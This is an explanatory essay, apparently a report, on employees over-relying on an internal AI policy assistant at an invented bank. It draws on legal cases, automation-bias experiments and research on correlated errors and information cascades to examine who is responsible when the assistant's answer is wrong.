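The model assumes that workers calculate like this, but real workers may not. One experiment in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) fits the model, though, since over-reliance fell when the bonus for doing the task properly rose.

Whether the employee in the £1,000 case over-relies depends on what counts as a reasonable check. If a reasonable check is one worth making for the organisation, the employee can over-rely while making a sensible choice for themselves. Because the choice is sensible for them, making the check cheaper would do more to change it than warning them about automation bias. If the check cost £1 instead of £4, it would be worth making for the employee in cases above £625.

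A further difficulty is that the manager needs to know something about the policy to judge how much harm a wrong answer could do. Someone who has never heard that gifts to public officials need approval will think that only £75 is at stake with the hamper.

### The argument for following the more accurate source

If the assistant is right more often than the colleague at the next desk, it can seem perverse to tell staff to be wary of it. The argument goes like this:

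1. The assistant answers policy questions correctly more often than a colleague does.
2. Someone who wants the right answer should use the source that is right more often.
3. Mixing a better source's answer with a worse source's opinion, including one's own, makes the result less accurate on average.
4. So staff should follow the assistant and set other opinions aside.

Philosophers call this the track-record argument and have mostly applied it to human experts. Lange (2025) sets out a version for AI systems in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, then rejects it. The argument has force because people often override good advice on a hunch, and they would do better if they stopped.

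The first premise may well be true on average, but the manager's question is not typical. Suppose that at the invented bank 900 of every 1,000 questions are simple ones, about leave or forms, and 100 involve exceptions or recent changes. The assistant gets 98% of the simple questions right and 60% of the others, while an experienced colleague gets 91% and 80%. The assistant is more accurate overall, at about 94% to the colleague's 90%, but the colleague is the better choice for a question about a gift to a city councillor. Neither can be right about the charity donation until the policy owner decides.

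The second premise depends largely on the alternative to using the assistant. The policy owner is a better source but may take two days to reply, so the assistant should be compared with what the manager would actually do in the meantime. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) treats over-reliance as the more serious error for community health workers. A worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on training, supervisors and peers, while one who accepts a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. A manager who rejects the assistant's answer and waits for compliance is similarly safe, but one who guesses instead may be worse off than if they had followed the answer.

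The third premise fails when the two sources make different mistakes. Suppose the assistant is wrong on 5% of questions and the colleague on 10%, and that their errors are independent. Both are then wrong on 0.5% of questions. If the manager asks both and goes to the policy owner whenever they disagree, the owner gets about 14% of the questions, and at most 0.5% of the answers the manager acts on are wrong, compared with 5% from following the assistant alone. Asking the colleague as well therefore removes at least nine-tenths of the errors, even though the colleague is less accurate than the assistant.

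Checking the assistant's answer against a colleague's works only if the colleague's answer is independent. If the colleague asked the assistant last week, the two answers will agree and the manager will learn nothing from the comparison. Accuracy per answer also doesn't measure how many people get the same wrong answer, which can be thousands with an assistant but only a few with a colleague.

For plain questions with little at stake, staff should normally follow a well-tested assistant and should not overrule it on a hunch. Lange holds a similar view, that people should give a reliable AI's answer a lot of weight but not defer to it when the question falls outside the area where the system has proved reliable, the system has known biases or recurring errors, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or the user has evidence that the system probably did not consider.

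The last condition would help a manager who remembers an email about a new gift limit, but not one who never saw it. For the second manager, perhaps none of the four conditions applies. The conditions also don't account for the size of the loss, so they need to be used with the checking rule, because an answer that gives no cause for suspicion can still be worth checking if a mistake would lead to a large loss.

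### Who is responsible when the official tool is wrong

Suppose the manager sends the £75 hamper after the invented bank's assistant answers that gifts up to £100 need no approval, and an audit finds the gift. The manager has broken a rule by following an answer from the tool the bank provided for looking up its rules.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is the best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for such answers. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that travellers could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled, but linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought flights for C$1,630.36, and Air Canada refused his claim for the reduced fare.

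Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another, and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care. Moffatt received C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

The part about the website should apply easily to staff, because a policy assistant is no more a separate person than a customer chatbot is. The rest applies less well. The tribunal based Air Canada's duty of care on the relationship between a service provider and a consumer, though employers can have a similar duty. The tribunal took its legal test from *Queen v. Cognos* (1993), in which the Supreme Court of Canada held an employer liable for misleading a job applicant. But staff would find it harder to show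 that they reasonably relied on the answer, since they have usually had training on the policy and can ask its owner. Moffatt also wanted money back, while the manager wants to avoid being disciplined.

Lawyers have been cautious about the case's significance. Barry Sookman (2024) described it as an incremental development of the law, and Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it "a low-level decision" with rather superficial analysis. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms without producing them, so the tribunal never decided whether suitable terms would have protected it. A bank whose terms of use tell staff that the assistant's answers are not policy might have a stronger defence than Air Canada did.

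Whether the answer counts as the bank's word depends on two separate questions: whether it changes the rule, which only the policy owner can do, and whether it excuses the manager. American rules on the conduct of federal employees, which also cover gifts, address the second question for advice from people. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), an agency will not discipline an employee who relied in good faith on an agency ethics official's advice, if the employee disclosed all the relevant circumstances. The version current in February 2026, reproduced by CustomsMobile, has the same protection. The eCFR, the government's online edition, has a parallel provision for formal advisory opinions.

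The rule protects people who asked an ethics official and does not mention software. A bank could extend the same protection to people who ask its policy assistant, but the condition about disclosure would be a problem because an ethics official can ask who the client is, which the assistant did not do.

An employer's advice cannot excuse people from the law. In *OPM v. Richmond*, the U.S. Supreme Court (1990) considered the case of a retired Navy employee who had asked Navy personnel staff how much he could earn without losing his disability benefits. They told him the old rule and, according to a brief from the U.S. Department of Justice, also gave him an official letter that had been correct when written but was out of date, like the regional page at the invented bank. He earned too much and lost six months of benefits, and the Court held that the bad advice did not entitle him to money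 that the statute denied him. The government's personnel agency, OPM, has since applied the ruling to a federal employee's claim. A private bank has more freedom because it can forgive a breach of its own £50 limit, but it cannot excuse an employee from the law against bribery.

Professionals can also remain personally responsible for their duties when they use an AI assistant. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a lawyer used his firm's in-house AI platform to add cases to a court filing, and eight of the nine cases cited did not exist. The U.S. District Court for the District of Wyoming's *Order on Sanctions and Other Disciplinary Action* (2025) treated checking a filing before signing it as a duty that a lawyer cannot delegate. Although the lawyer was new to using AI this way and apologised promptly, the judge fined him $3,000 and removed his permission to appear in the case. Two colleagues who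 had signed the filing without reading it were fined $1,000 each (LawNext, 2025). This was clearly over-reliance, since looking up any one of the eight cases would have exposed the problem. However, the lawyers broke a duty to the court, and a manager who misreads a gifts policy usually has no comparable duty to anyone outside the organisation.

None of these authorities concerns an employer that disciplined someone for following its own policy assistant. British financial regulation does put some of the burden on firms. They must take all reasonable steps to make sure that staff understand how the regulator's conduct rules apply to them, according to Buzzacott's *Culture, conduct, and accountability*. The bank's own gift limits are not part of those rules, but a bank whose assistant misstated the limits would find it harder to show that it had met the duty. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View*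 (2026) describes a bill introduced in May 2026 that would remove some of the statutory requirements around the conduct rules.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) also considers its existing accountability rules for senior managers relevant to the safe use of AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reported that a parliamentary committee had called on the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on how those rules apply when AI causes harm.

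In the hamper case, the bank seems to bear most of the responsibility. It left the old page in the corpus, offered the assistant for exactly this kind of question and built the assistant not to ask who the client was. The manager would bear more responsibility if they had known that the client was a councillor and that this mattered, or if they had ignored a warning that the page was old.

An instruction under every answer to verify it would do little to change this. It would shift more of the blame to employees without making the check any quicker. Lloyds reported that its assistant saved 39 seconds per search, and a six-minute check after every answer would take about nine times as long as that. Staff who are expected to work at the faster speed will probably ignore the instruction, and the bank would have a hard time claiming it believed they were checking.

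## What studies show about staff deferring to automated answers

Since the 1990s, researchers have run experiments in which they deliberately give people wrong automated advice and count how many follow it. In most of these experiments many people do, but the counts are easy to misread.

Deference means accepting an answer because of where it comes from, without weighing its content. A manager who sends a £75 hamper after an AI assistant says policy allows it may be deferring, but they may also have found the assistant's explanation convincing or already thought the gift was fine. Most experiments record only whether people followed the advice, so a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that they deferred.

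### Flight simulators and consultants

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people on a simulated flight task with and without a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended what to do. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the participants were 80 student volunteers, half of whom had the aid. Those with only their instruments did better.

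The students with the aid made errors of omission, missing things the computer failed to flag, and errors of commission, following its wrong recommendations. A policy assistant can cause an error of omission by leaving out the exception for public officials, or an error of commission by giving the old £100 limit.

*Automation*, a related report, compared the same events with and without the aid. Having the aid caused people to miss events, but it modestly improved their performance wherever it made no mistake. Whether such an aid helps overall depends on how often it fails and how much harm a failure does. The participants were students using a basic simulator, so the results cannot show whether it would help real pilots, let alone bankers.

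Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found that people become complacent about automation when they have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with it for their attention. The manager fits this description quite well, because the hamper is a small errand and their attention is on closing a deal.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) extended this research to office work. The experiment, first circulated in 2023, involved 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, who worked with no AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in writing prompts. On 18 realistic tasks that suited the model, the consultants with AI were much more productive. On a business case that GPT-4 handled badly, they reached the correct answer less often than the consultants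 without it.

GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one might well solve that case. The more lasting problem is that tasks an AI does badly can look no harder to the person doing them than tasks it does well. At the invented bank, questions about annual leave and about a gift to a councillor are each one line long, and the assistant answers both neatly in a few seconds.

### Following a wrong answer

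Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They tested for it by giving 1,372 people puzzles that tempt them into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. The tempting answer is 10p for the ball, but the correct answer is 5p.

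In the first of three studies, 121 people worked on seven puzzles alone, and 238 could open a chat with GPT-4o next to each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the AI give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, always with a short explanation. People opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed right answers 92.7% of the time and wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

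The second figure is a measured over-reliance rate. It is alarming, but it overstates the AI's effect because the AI gave the wrong answer that people tend to reach on their own. People who worked alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong, so many of those counted as following the AI would have made the same mistake without it.

Accuracy is a better guide. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with access to the AI got 71.0% right when its advice was correct and 31.5% right when it was wrong. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points on average, but that average includes people who never opened the chat. If the advice affected only those who did, it lowered their accuracy by about 27 points. This assumption seems fair, because in the second study people who used the chat at most once did about as well as people with no AI. A 27-point loss is large, but much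 smaller than 80%.

The same figures offer some support for using the AI. Even though about half of its answers were wrong, people with access to it averaged about 51%, against 46% for people without. If people had followed it at the same rates regardless of its accuracy, it would have had to be wrong on nearly two-thirds of the puzzles before access lowered their average score. This is limited reassurance for a bank, because every puzzle counted equally, whereas some policy mistakes are more serious than others.

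Access to the AI also raised people's average confidence to 77%, compared with 65% for those working alone. Confidence was not significantly lower among people who had received more of the wrong answers, so a compliance officer would probably learn little by asking the manager how sure they are.

A 30-second time limit made it harder to recover from bad advice. Across the three studies, people who consulted the AI and received a wrong answer rejected it and found the right one 19.7% of the time, but only 6.2% of the time under the time limit. In the third study, people who earned money for right answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% for those who received neither payment nor feedback.

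Participants were more likely to follow the AI's mistakes if they said they trusted AI more, and less likely if they scored higher on a short reasoning test. The exact percentages are unlikely to hold for bank staff, because participants had nothing like a policy document to consult and the puzzles had no consequences beyond the experiment.

### Fewer people say they don't know

The manager can also ask compliance instead of deciding. An assistant that always gives an answer may make them less likely to do so.

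*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person received six hard questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that were unlikely to appear in AI training data and a model that got almost all of the questions wrong. In one experiment, they wrote the wrong answers in advance. The table shows the share of questions that people declined.

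| Experiment | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Live AI, on request | 36% | 6% |
| Prepared wrong answers, on request | 44% | 3% |
| People also rated their confidence | 17% | 1% |
| The same, with money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| No confidence ratings | 32% | 2% |
| The same, with reminders of the money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| AI answer shown automatically | 35% | 1% |
| The same, with reminders of the money at stake | 39% | 7% |

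When money was at stake, people won 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and lost nothing for declining to answer. These stakes made people with the AI slightly more willing to decline, but still far less willing than people without it. Whether they had asked for the AI's answer or simply saw it on the screen made little difference.

In the experiment that measured confidence, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% when no money was at stake. Average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

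The participants' trust was understandable. They had no way of knowing that the researchers had picked questions the AI would fail, and, as Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge, following an AI is usually rational. A bank with a good assistant wants fewer emails to compliance, but it should worry about how complete the change was. Nearly all the advice deserved doubt, yet people held back on only 1% to 8% of the questions. If bank staff behave at all similarly, the policy owner will stop hearing about many of the cases that only they can decide, such as the donation to a client's charity.

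### Professionals and their own subject

Experiments with film trivia and puzzles don't show whether people do better in their own line of work. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI (Gaudeul, Arrigoni et al.). Some participants got an AI that the researchers had designed to be fair, while others got a generic one that discriminated.

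Gaudeul and colleagues reported in a conference abstract that the professionals followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases. That is well below the rates in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, but the two aren't comparable because the 55% includes decisions the professionals would have made anyway. More importantly, the rate was the same whether or not the AI discriminated. The Commission's own summary (EU Policy Lab, 2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

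A likely reason is that discrimination shows up across many decisions, while each person sees one at a time, so turning down a particular applicant can look sensible. The manager with the hamper is in a similar position, since nothing about a single answer of "£100" suggests that it came from an old page. Interview participants also said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers saw a need for guidance on when to override an AI. Being a professional doesn't help much if the employer has never said what counts as a good reason to disagree.

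Radiologists have been easier to test because their answers can be marked right or wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

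| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These radiologists had the mammogram in front of them, just as a careful manager might have the policy open in another window. The wrong suggestions still led most of them to miss what they would presumably have seen on their own. Experience helped a good deal, but the very experienced radiologists still misread more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong.

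Right suggestions may have contributed to the gap between the columns by raising the figures on the left. In Shaw and Nave's first study, nearly two-thirds of the equivalent gap came from right advice helping and about a third from wrong advice hurting. Because reading a mammogram takes judgement, the mammogram study is also more relevant to borderline policy questions than to plain limits such as "£50", which need none.

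Training in how AI works doesn't remove the problem either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six invented cases. All the physicians could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. The researchers planted clinically significant errors in the ChatGPT suggestions given to one group, and that group's diagnostic reasoning scores were significantly lower. All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial can't show how much worse they would have done without it. But 20 hours is more training than most banks are likely to give staff who want to ask an assistant about gift policy.

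### When people discount the machine

Another line of research found that people trust computers too little. Dietvorst and colleagues reported in 2015 that people often stop using an algorithm after they see it make a mistake, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 2019, Logg and colleagues found "algorithm appreciation", a preference for an algorithm's judgement over a person's. Shaw and Nave describe this preference as common in structured tasks. If aversion were the rule, a bank would have to worry more about staff ignoring a good assistant than about them relying on its wrong answers.

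*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser and could change their answers. In three of the four experiments, the adviser was always an AI. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. The researchers used the fifth conversation to measure how much influence the adviser still had.

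When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an AI that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for one that had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the AI that had been wrong was at least as persuasive as the one that had been right (48% compared with 38%).

People can learn to distrust an AI, but only if they find out that it was wrong. In the hamper example, the manager probably won't find out, because the client says thank you and nothing else happens. If an audit finds the gift a year later, the manager may not remember where the answer came from. Staff who learn only from the mistakes they notice, such as broken links, may have a fair idea of how well the assistant finds forms but very little idea of how accurately it states limits.

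An AI's good record could make its next mistake more persuasive. In the fourth experiment of Jones and colleagues, an AI that had already given four right answers persuaded people in 90% of disagreements, compared with 74% for an AI they had not used before. However, the researchers chose that comparison after seeing the data, and their planned comparison found no significant rise. Trust in the AI seems to have started high and fallen only when people saw it make a mistake.

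That experiment also compared the AI with human advisers, who were other participants. In the first conversation, the AI persuaded people in 83% of disagreements and the humans in 50%. This difference may not be simple deference to a machine. Participants with a human adviser could not tell whether they were talking to a person or an AI, and 53% of them guessed that it was an AI. Those who thought so were persuaded about as often as those who didn't.

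The AI's advantage may have come from what it wrote. Its messages were about four times as long as the humans', and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, while the humans did so in 13%. In another of the experiments, a conversation with the AI changed many more minds than a statement of its recommendation alone. If that explanation is right, much of what researchers count as deference is ordinary persuasion by a fluent argument. A policy assistant that explains a wrong answer well would then be more dangerous than one that gives only the figure, such as "£100".

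People who were confident in their original answer were harder to persuade. A compliance officer who knows the gifts policy would therefore be less likely to be misled than the manager, who is asking because they don't know it.

People may also follow advice only when it suits them. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, who study decisions in the public sector, call this "selective adherence" and distinguish it from automation bias. The Joint Research Centre's experiment on hiring and lending decisions found mixed evidence for it. Professionals tended to endorse suggestions that fitted their own leanings, but their preferences influenced their choices no more with an AI than without one.

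People sometimes fail to benefit from a good answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews a trial by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 members of the public used language models to work out what was wrong in ten medical scenarios. The models on their own identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people using whatever they normally would. Something went wrong in the exchange between person and model. Deference can't explain the result, because participants would have done much better by repeating the answers the models gave when tested alone.

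The trial shows what a bank can miss when it tests its assistant with complete, well-written questions. A manager who never mentions that the client is a councillor can get the wrong answer from an assistant that would otherwise have been right. The error then comes from the missing detail rather than from the manager's trust in AI.

### What people say about their own checking

Blanchard and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues, in which people with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking when they used it, while those with more confidence in their own ability at the task reported more. This fits the experiments, where people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes, and people who were more confident in their own answers were less likely to.

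But the survey can't show whether checking the AI's work often lowers people's confidence in it or low confidence makes them check more often. The survey also depends on people noticing how hard they think and being willing to report it honestly. An employee whose bank has told them to verify every answer has a reason to say they do.

Satisfaction with an AI is also a poor guide to the accuracy of decisions made with it. In one experiment that Blanchard and colleagues discuss, people who used an AI search tool to choose a car found it more satisfying even when their decisions were less accurate. They also point out that most studies record only whether people relied on an answer, not whether they doubted it or tried to check it. A bank that logs how often staff open the source link has better evidence than a survey would provide, although staff may open a link without reading the source.

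### How far this reaches a question about policy

None of the experiments above is a direct test, which would give employees a working policy assistant, make a known share of its answers wrong and record what the employees did next. Blanchard and colleagues looked specifically for research on AI advisers that an organisation endorses, including employers' own tools, and found in their review that direct studies in real settings are rare.

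The closest study is a small experiment on security rules. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people to imagine that a company had hired them to work from home and sent them a laptop that nobody had set up. A company chatbot would tell them how to secure it. They had to choose a password and deal with the firewall, antivirus, encryption and screen lock on a real Windows system. The chatbot gave sound advice for the first three tasks. For the last two, the researchers secretly switched to a version they had trained to give bad advice, such as using a password of three or four characters.

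Eight of the 15 participants followed all of the chatbot's bad advice, four followed some of it and three followed none. Many had doubts. Across the tasks with bad advice, participants distrusted the chatbot 17 times and trusted it 11 times. One participant opened the firewall ports as instructed while admitting to "little confidence in their correctness", because they had no experience with firewalls.

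People's existing knowledge affected which advice they trusted. Most balked at switching off the screen lock, but more people trusted the advice to run several antivirus programs at once, which sounds like extra protection but causes problems. A wrong gift limit is more like the antivirus advice. Anyone can see that a three-letter password is odd, but a manager has no instinct for whether a gift limit should be £50 or £100, because both are equally plausible.

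Participants also judged the chatbot by what they could see, trusting it less when it sent them to a button that wasn't there and more when its directions worked. Even the good version sometimes gave questionable advice on its own, and hardly anyone challenged it. As one would expect from the feedback experiments, people marked the assistant down for errors that wasted a minute of their time but missed errors that could do damage.

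A few people rejected good advice. One would have encrypted the laptop only if the employer had directly told them to, and did not expect a chatbot to represent the employer's policies accurately. It makes sense for a bank to encourage that caution, although the advice was right in this case.

The experiment was small, and its design encouraged compliance. Participants thought they were testing the chatbot's usefulness, were told to ask it, and had no internet access, colleague or policy document to consult. Lit and colleagues also excluded security professionals. Twelve out of 15 is therefore a poor guide to how many bank employees would follow a wrong answer, but the doubts that participants reported and then ignored are harder to dismiss.

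Bank staff can usually open the policy themselves, which should make them less likely to follow wrong answers. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify, and a gift limit is very easy to verify. How much this helps depends on whether staff check. Participants in the experiments by Shaw and Nave, Marcoccia and colleagues, and Lit and colleagues had no source to check, so the results don't show how often people would. In the hamper case, many staff who checked would still be misled, because the link opens the old page.

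Staff might also check answers about rules more carefully than answers about films, because they may know that some subjects are riskier. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that compared how closely people examine different types of content, so this remains a guess.

No employer told Marcoccia and colleagues' participants to use the AI. Banks do tell their staff to use one, and this official approval probably makes staff more willing to accept what it says. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that users may treat a tool's answers as checked when an organisation promotes it as reliable or already vetted. They also note that researchers have barely studied the effect of putting the organisation's name on the tool.

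Approval may also matter because it gives employees an excuse. Someone who follows the official assistant and turns out to be wrong can point to it afterwards, which they can't do with a hunch. Laboratory experiments leave this out almost entirely, because participants don't face a disciplinary meeting if they are wrong.

*CHOIR* (2025) is the nearest thing to a field study, though it did not test deference. It describes how people in four university research labs used a chatbot that answered questions from internal documents. Over a month, they asked it 107 questions. Some valued being able to ask privately because they were afraid their questions were stupid. Lab directors also found an unplanned use for it. After updating a document, one asked the chatbot about it in a public channel, both to check the answer and to let everyone know about the change. At the invented bank, a policy owner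 who did the same with the new gift limit might have caught the old page on the first day.

The manager has already picked out the hamper and would like to hear that it's fine. Many questions about internal policy are like this, since people seldom ask whether they may do something they don't want to do.

Research on freelancers gives some idea of how people read rules that restrict them. In *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), freelancers interpreted clients' policies on AI use without help from an assistant. They often overestimated how much AI use a policy allowed when it discouraged AI, and underestimated it when the policy encouraged AI. Wishful reading would not explain the underestimates, but uncertainty would explain both errors if unsure readers' guesses drift towards the middle. Interpretations varied widely under nearly every policy except an explicit ban, which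 is a good reason to word prohibitions explicitly, as in "no gifts to public officials without approval".

Even if wanting a yes doesn't change how people interpret a rule, it probably affects when they stop checking. A manager who is told that the limit is £100 has the answer they wanted. If the assistant had wrongly said £25, the same manager would have a reason to open the policy, ask a colleague or argue with compliance, and someone might discover the mistake within the hour. On this reasoning, a bank will hear about answers that are too strict but keep acting on ones that are too generous.

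## How one wrong answer spreads through an organisation

At the invented bank, one unapproved £75 hamper matters little, but if nobody reports the wrong answer behind it, that answer can reach many other people. The assistant may give it to everyone who asks, and staff may repeat it to colleagues who never asked. It may also end up in documents that the assistant later searches, or in the work of other AI systems. Meanwhile, the arguments and emails to compliance that used to expose such mistakes become rarer.

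### One answer for everyone who asks

Suppose all 10,000 staff at the invented bank ask whether a £75 hamper needs approval, and each has a 2% chance of getting a wrong answer. On average, 200 of them will get a wrong answer whether they ask colleagues or an assistant, but how much the actual number can differ from 200 depends on which they ask.

Suppose 10,000 people ask the same policy question and each has a 2% chance of getting a wrong answer. On average, 200 people will be wrong, whether they ask colleagues or an AI assistant. If everyone asks a different colleague and the colleagues' errors are independent, the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) is √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or 14, so the number of people with a wrong answer will nearly always fall between 160 and 240. If everyone gets the same answer from one assistant, the standard deviation is 1,400,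 because there is a 98% chance that nobody is wrong and a 2% chance that all 10,000 are.

Correlated error is the same mistake made by many people at once because they share a source. Most real cases fall between the two extremes. For *n* people with an error rate of *p*, where *ρ* is the correlation between any two people's errors,

$$\text{standard deviation}=\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)\,\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr)}$$

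| Correlation between two people's errors | Average number wrong | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 14 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 141 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 443 |
| 1 | 200 | 1,400 |

A correlation of 0.01 would be too small to notice between two employees, but among 10,000 it makes the standard deviation ten times as large, because they form nearly 50 million pairs.

The bottom row is unrealistic in one respect, because staff ask about many different things. If they ask 500 different questions, with 20 people asking each, and every question has an independent 2% chance of a shared wrong answer, the standard deviation is only about 63. Thousands of people can be wrong together only if they all need the same rule, as might happen with a gift limit in December.

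The harm to the bank probably grows faster than the number of breaches, so the correlation matters even though the average is the same. Compliance can deal with 200 scattered breaches as part of its ordinary work. If thousands of breaches had one cause, the bank would have to review every recent gift and would find it harder to use its defence under the Bribery Act.

### Why a second model may repeat the mistake

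A bank might try to protect itself by putting each question to a second model. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

$$P(\text{both wrong})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the models' error rates and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. If each model is wrong 2% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4 questions in 10,000. With a correlation of 0.3, both are wrong on about 63. One model alone would be wrong on 200, so the second model is still worth having, but about 16 times as many errors get through as would if the errors were independent.

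A correlation of 0.3 between two models' errors is realistic. In one set of tests on 15 models, Gorbett and colleagues measured 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Mixing families hardly changed how often both models accepted a false claim. The rate fell from 9.8% to 8.9% in those tests and rose slightly in another set. The models' individual error rates affected it more than whether they came from the same family.

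Better models will make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes may be the same across models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. This overlap was greater among more accurate models.

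Adding more models has the same problem, because they can all be wrong on the same questions. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges supplied about as much independent information as two would have. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), when independent errors would have produced fewer than one. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models, the share of questions every model gets wrong limits what any scheme for voting or choosing between them can achieve. There were almost no such questions in multiple-choice tests, but there were some in open-ended tests, and questions about a gifts policy are also open-ended.

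All of this concerns mistakes that come from the models, but at the invented bank the mistake is in the corpus. Two models that read the forgotten regional page will probably both answer £100, even if they were trained very differently.

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same model. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that a group of employers can make worse hiring decisions overall by adopting one algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each employer's own judgement. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, using language models to rate real CVs. If the employers had chosen independently, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview. When each employer used a language model picked at random, about 20% got none.

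The comparison with a bank is only partial. Kleinberg and Raghavan's result comes from employers competing for the same applicants, and managers don't compete for a gift limit. Peng and Garg have also argued that monoculture can benefit applicants on average, because those who get offers have more employers to choose from. The value of a fresh look does carry over. An applicant whom one employer misjudges may be judged more accurately by the next, and a manager who asks two colleagues may get two readings of the rule, but a manager who asks the same assistant twice is less likely to get a second reading.

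### Answers passed on without their caveats

Many people at the invented bank will get the wrong answer without opening the assistant. Suppose it tells the manager, "The regional gifts page allows up to £100 without approval. Limits can vary, so check the current policy." The manager tells a colleague, "Anything under £100 is fine." The colleague now has a limit with no source and no warning that it can vary, and may not know that it came from an AI system. This can happen without anyone being dishonest, because people shorten things when they repeat them and caveats are the easiest part to drop.

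People can copy one another's mistakes through what economists call an informational cascade. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) defines this as a situation where it makes sense to copy the people before you, whatever your own information suggests.

Suppose managers at the invented bank decide about hampers one after another. Each has a private hint about the limit, such as a half-remembered email, and each hint is right 70% of the time. Each manager can see what earlier managers did but not why. The first follows their own hint. The second does what the first did if their hint agrees, and tosses a coin if it doesn't. If the first two make the same choice, the third should copy them even if their own hint disagrees, and so should everyone after that.

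The first two managers both choose wrongly with probability 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or 19.5%. They both choose correctly 59.5% of the time. Otherwise their choices cancel out and the third manager is in the same position as the first. The overall chance of a wrong cascade is about 25%. If the managers had pooled their hints, they would almost certainly have found the right limit, but once a cascade starts, they ignore their own hints.

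Professionals can also be caught in cascades. Surgical fads and quack treatments have spread among doctors who relied on what their colleagues were doing (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, 2021). In laboratory tests, most people behave roughly as cascade theory predicts, though many don't (*How fragile are information cascades?*, 2017). The same paper mentions a result that wrong cascades can be avoided when some people don't reason as the theory assumes. A colleague who stubbornly trusts their own memory of a policy can therefore help stop a wrong answer from spreading.

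In a cascade, people adopt the views of those who decided before them. A policy assistant makes the start of a cascade more misleading, because the first two managers may seem to have reached the same view independently when both had asked the assistant.

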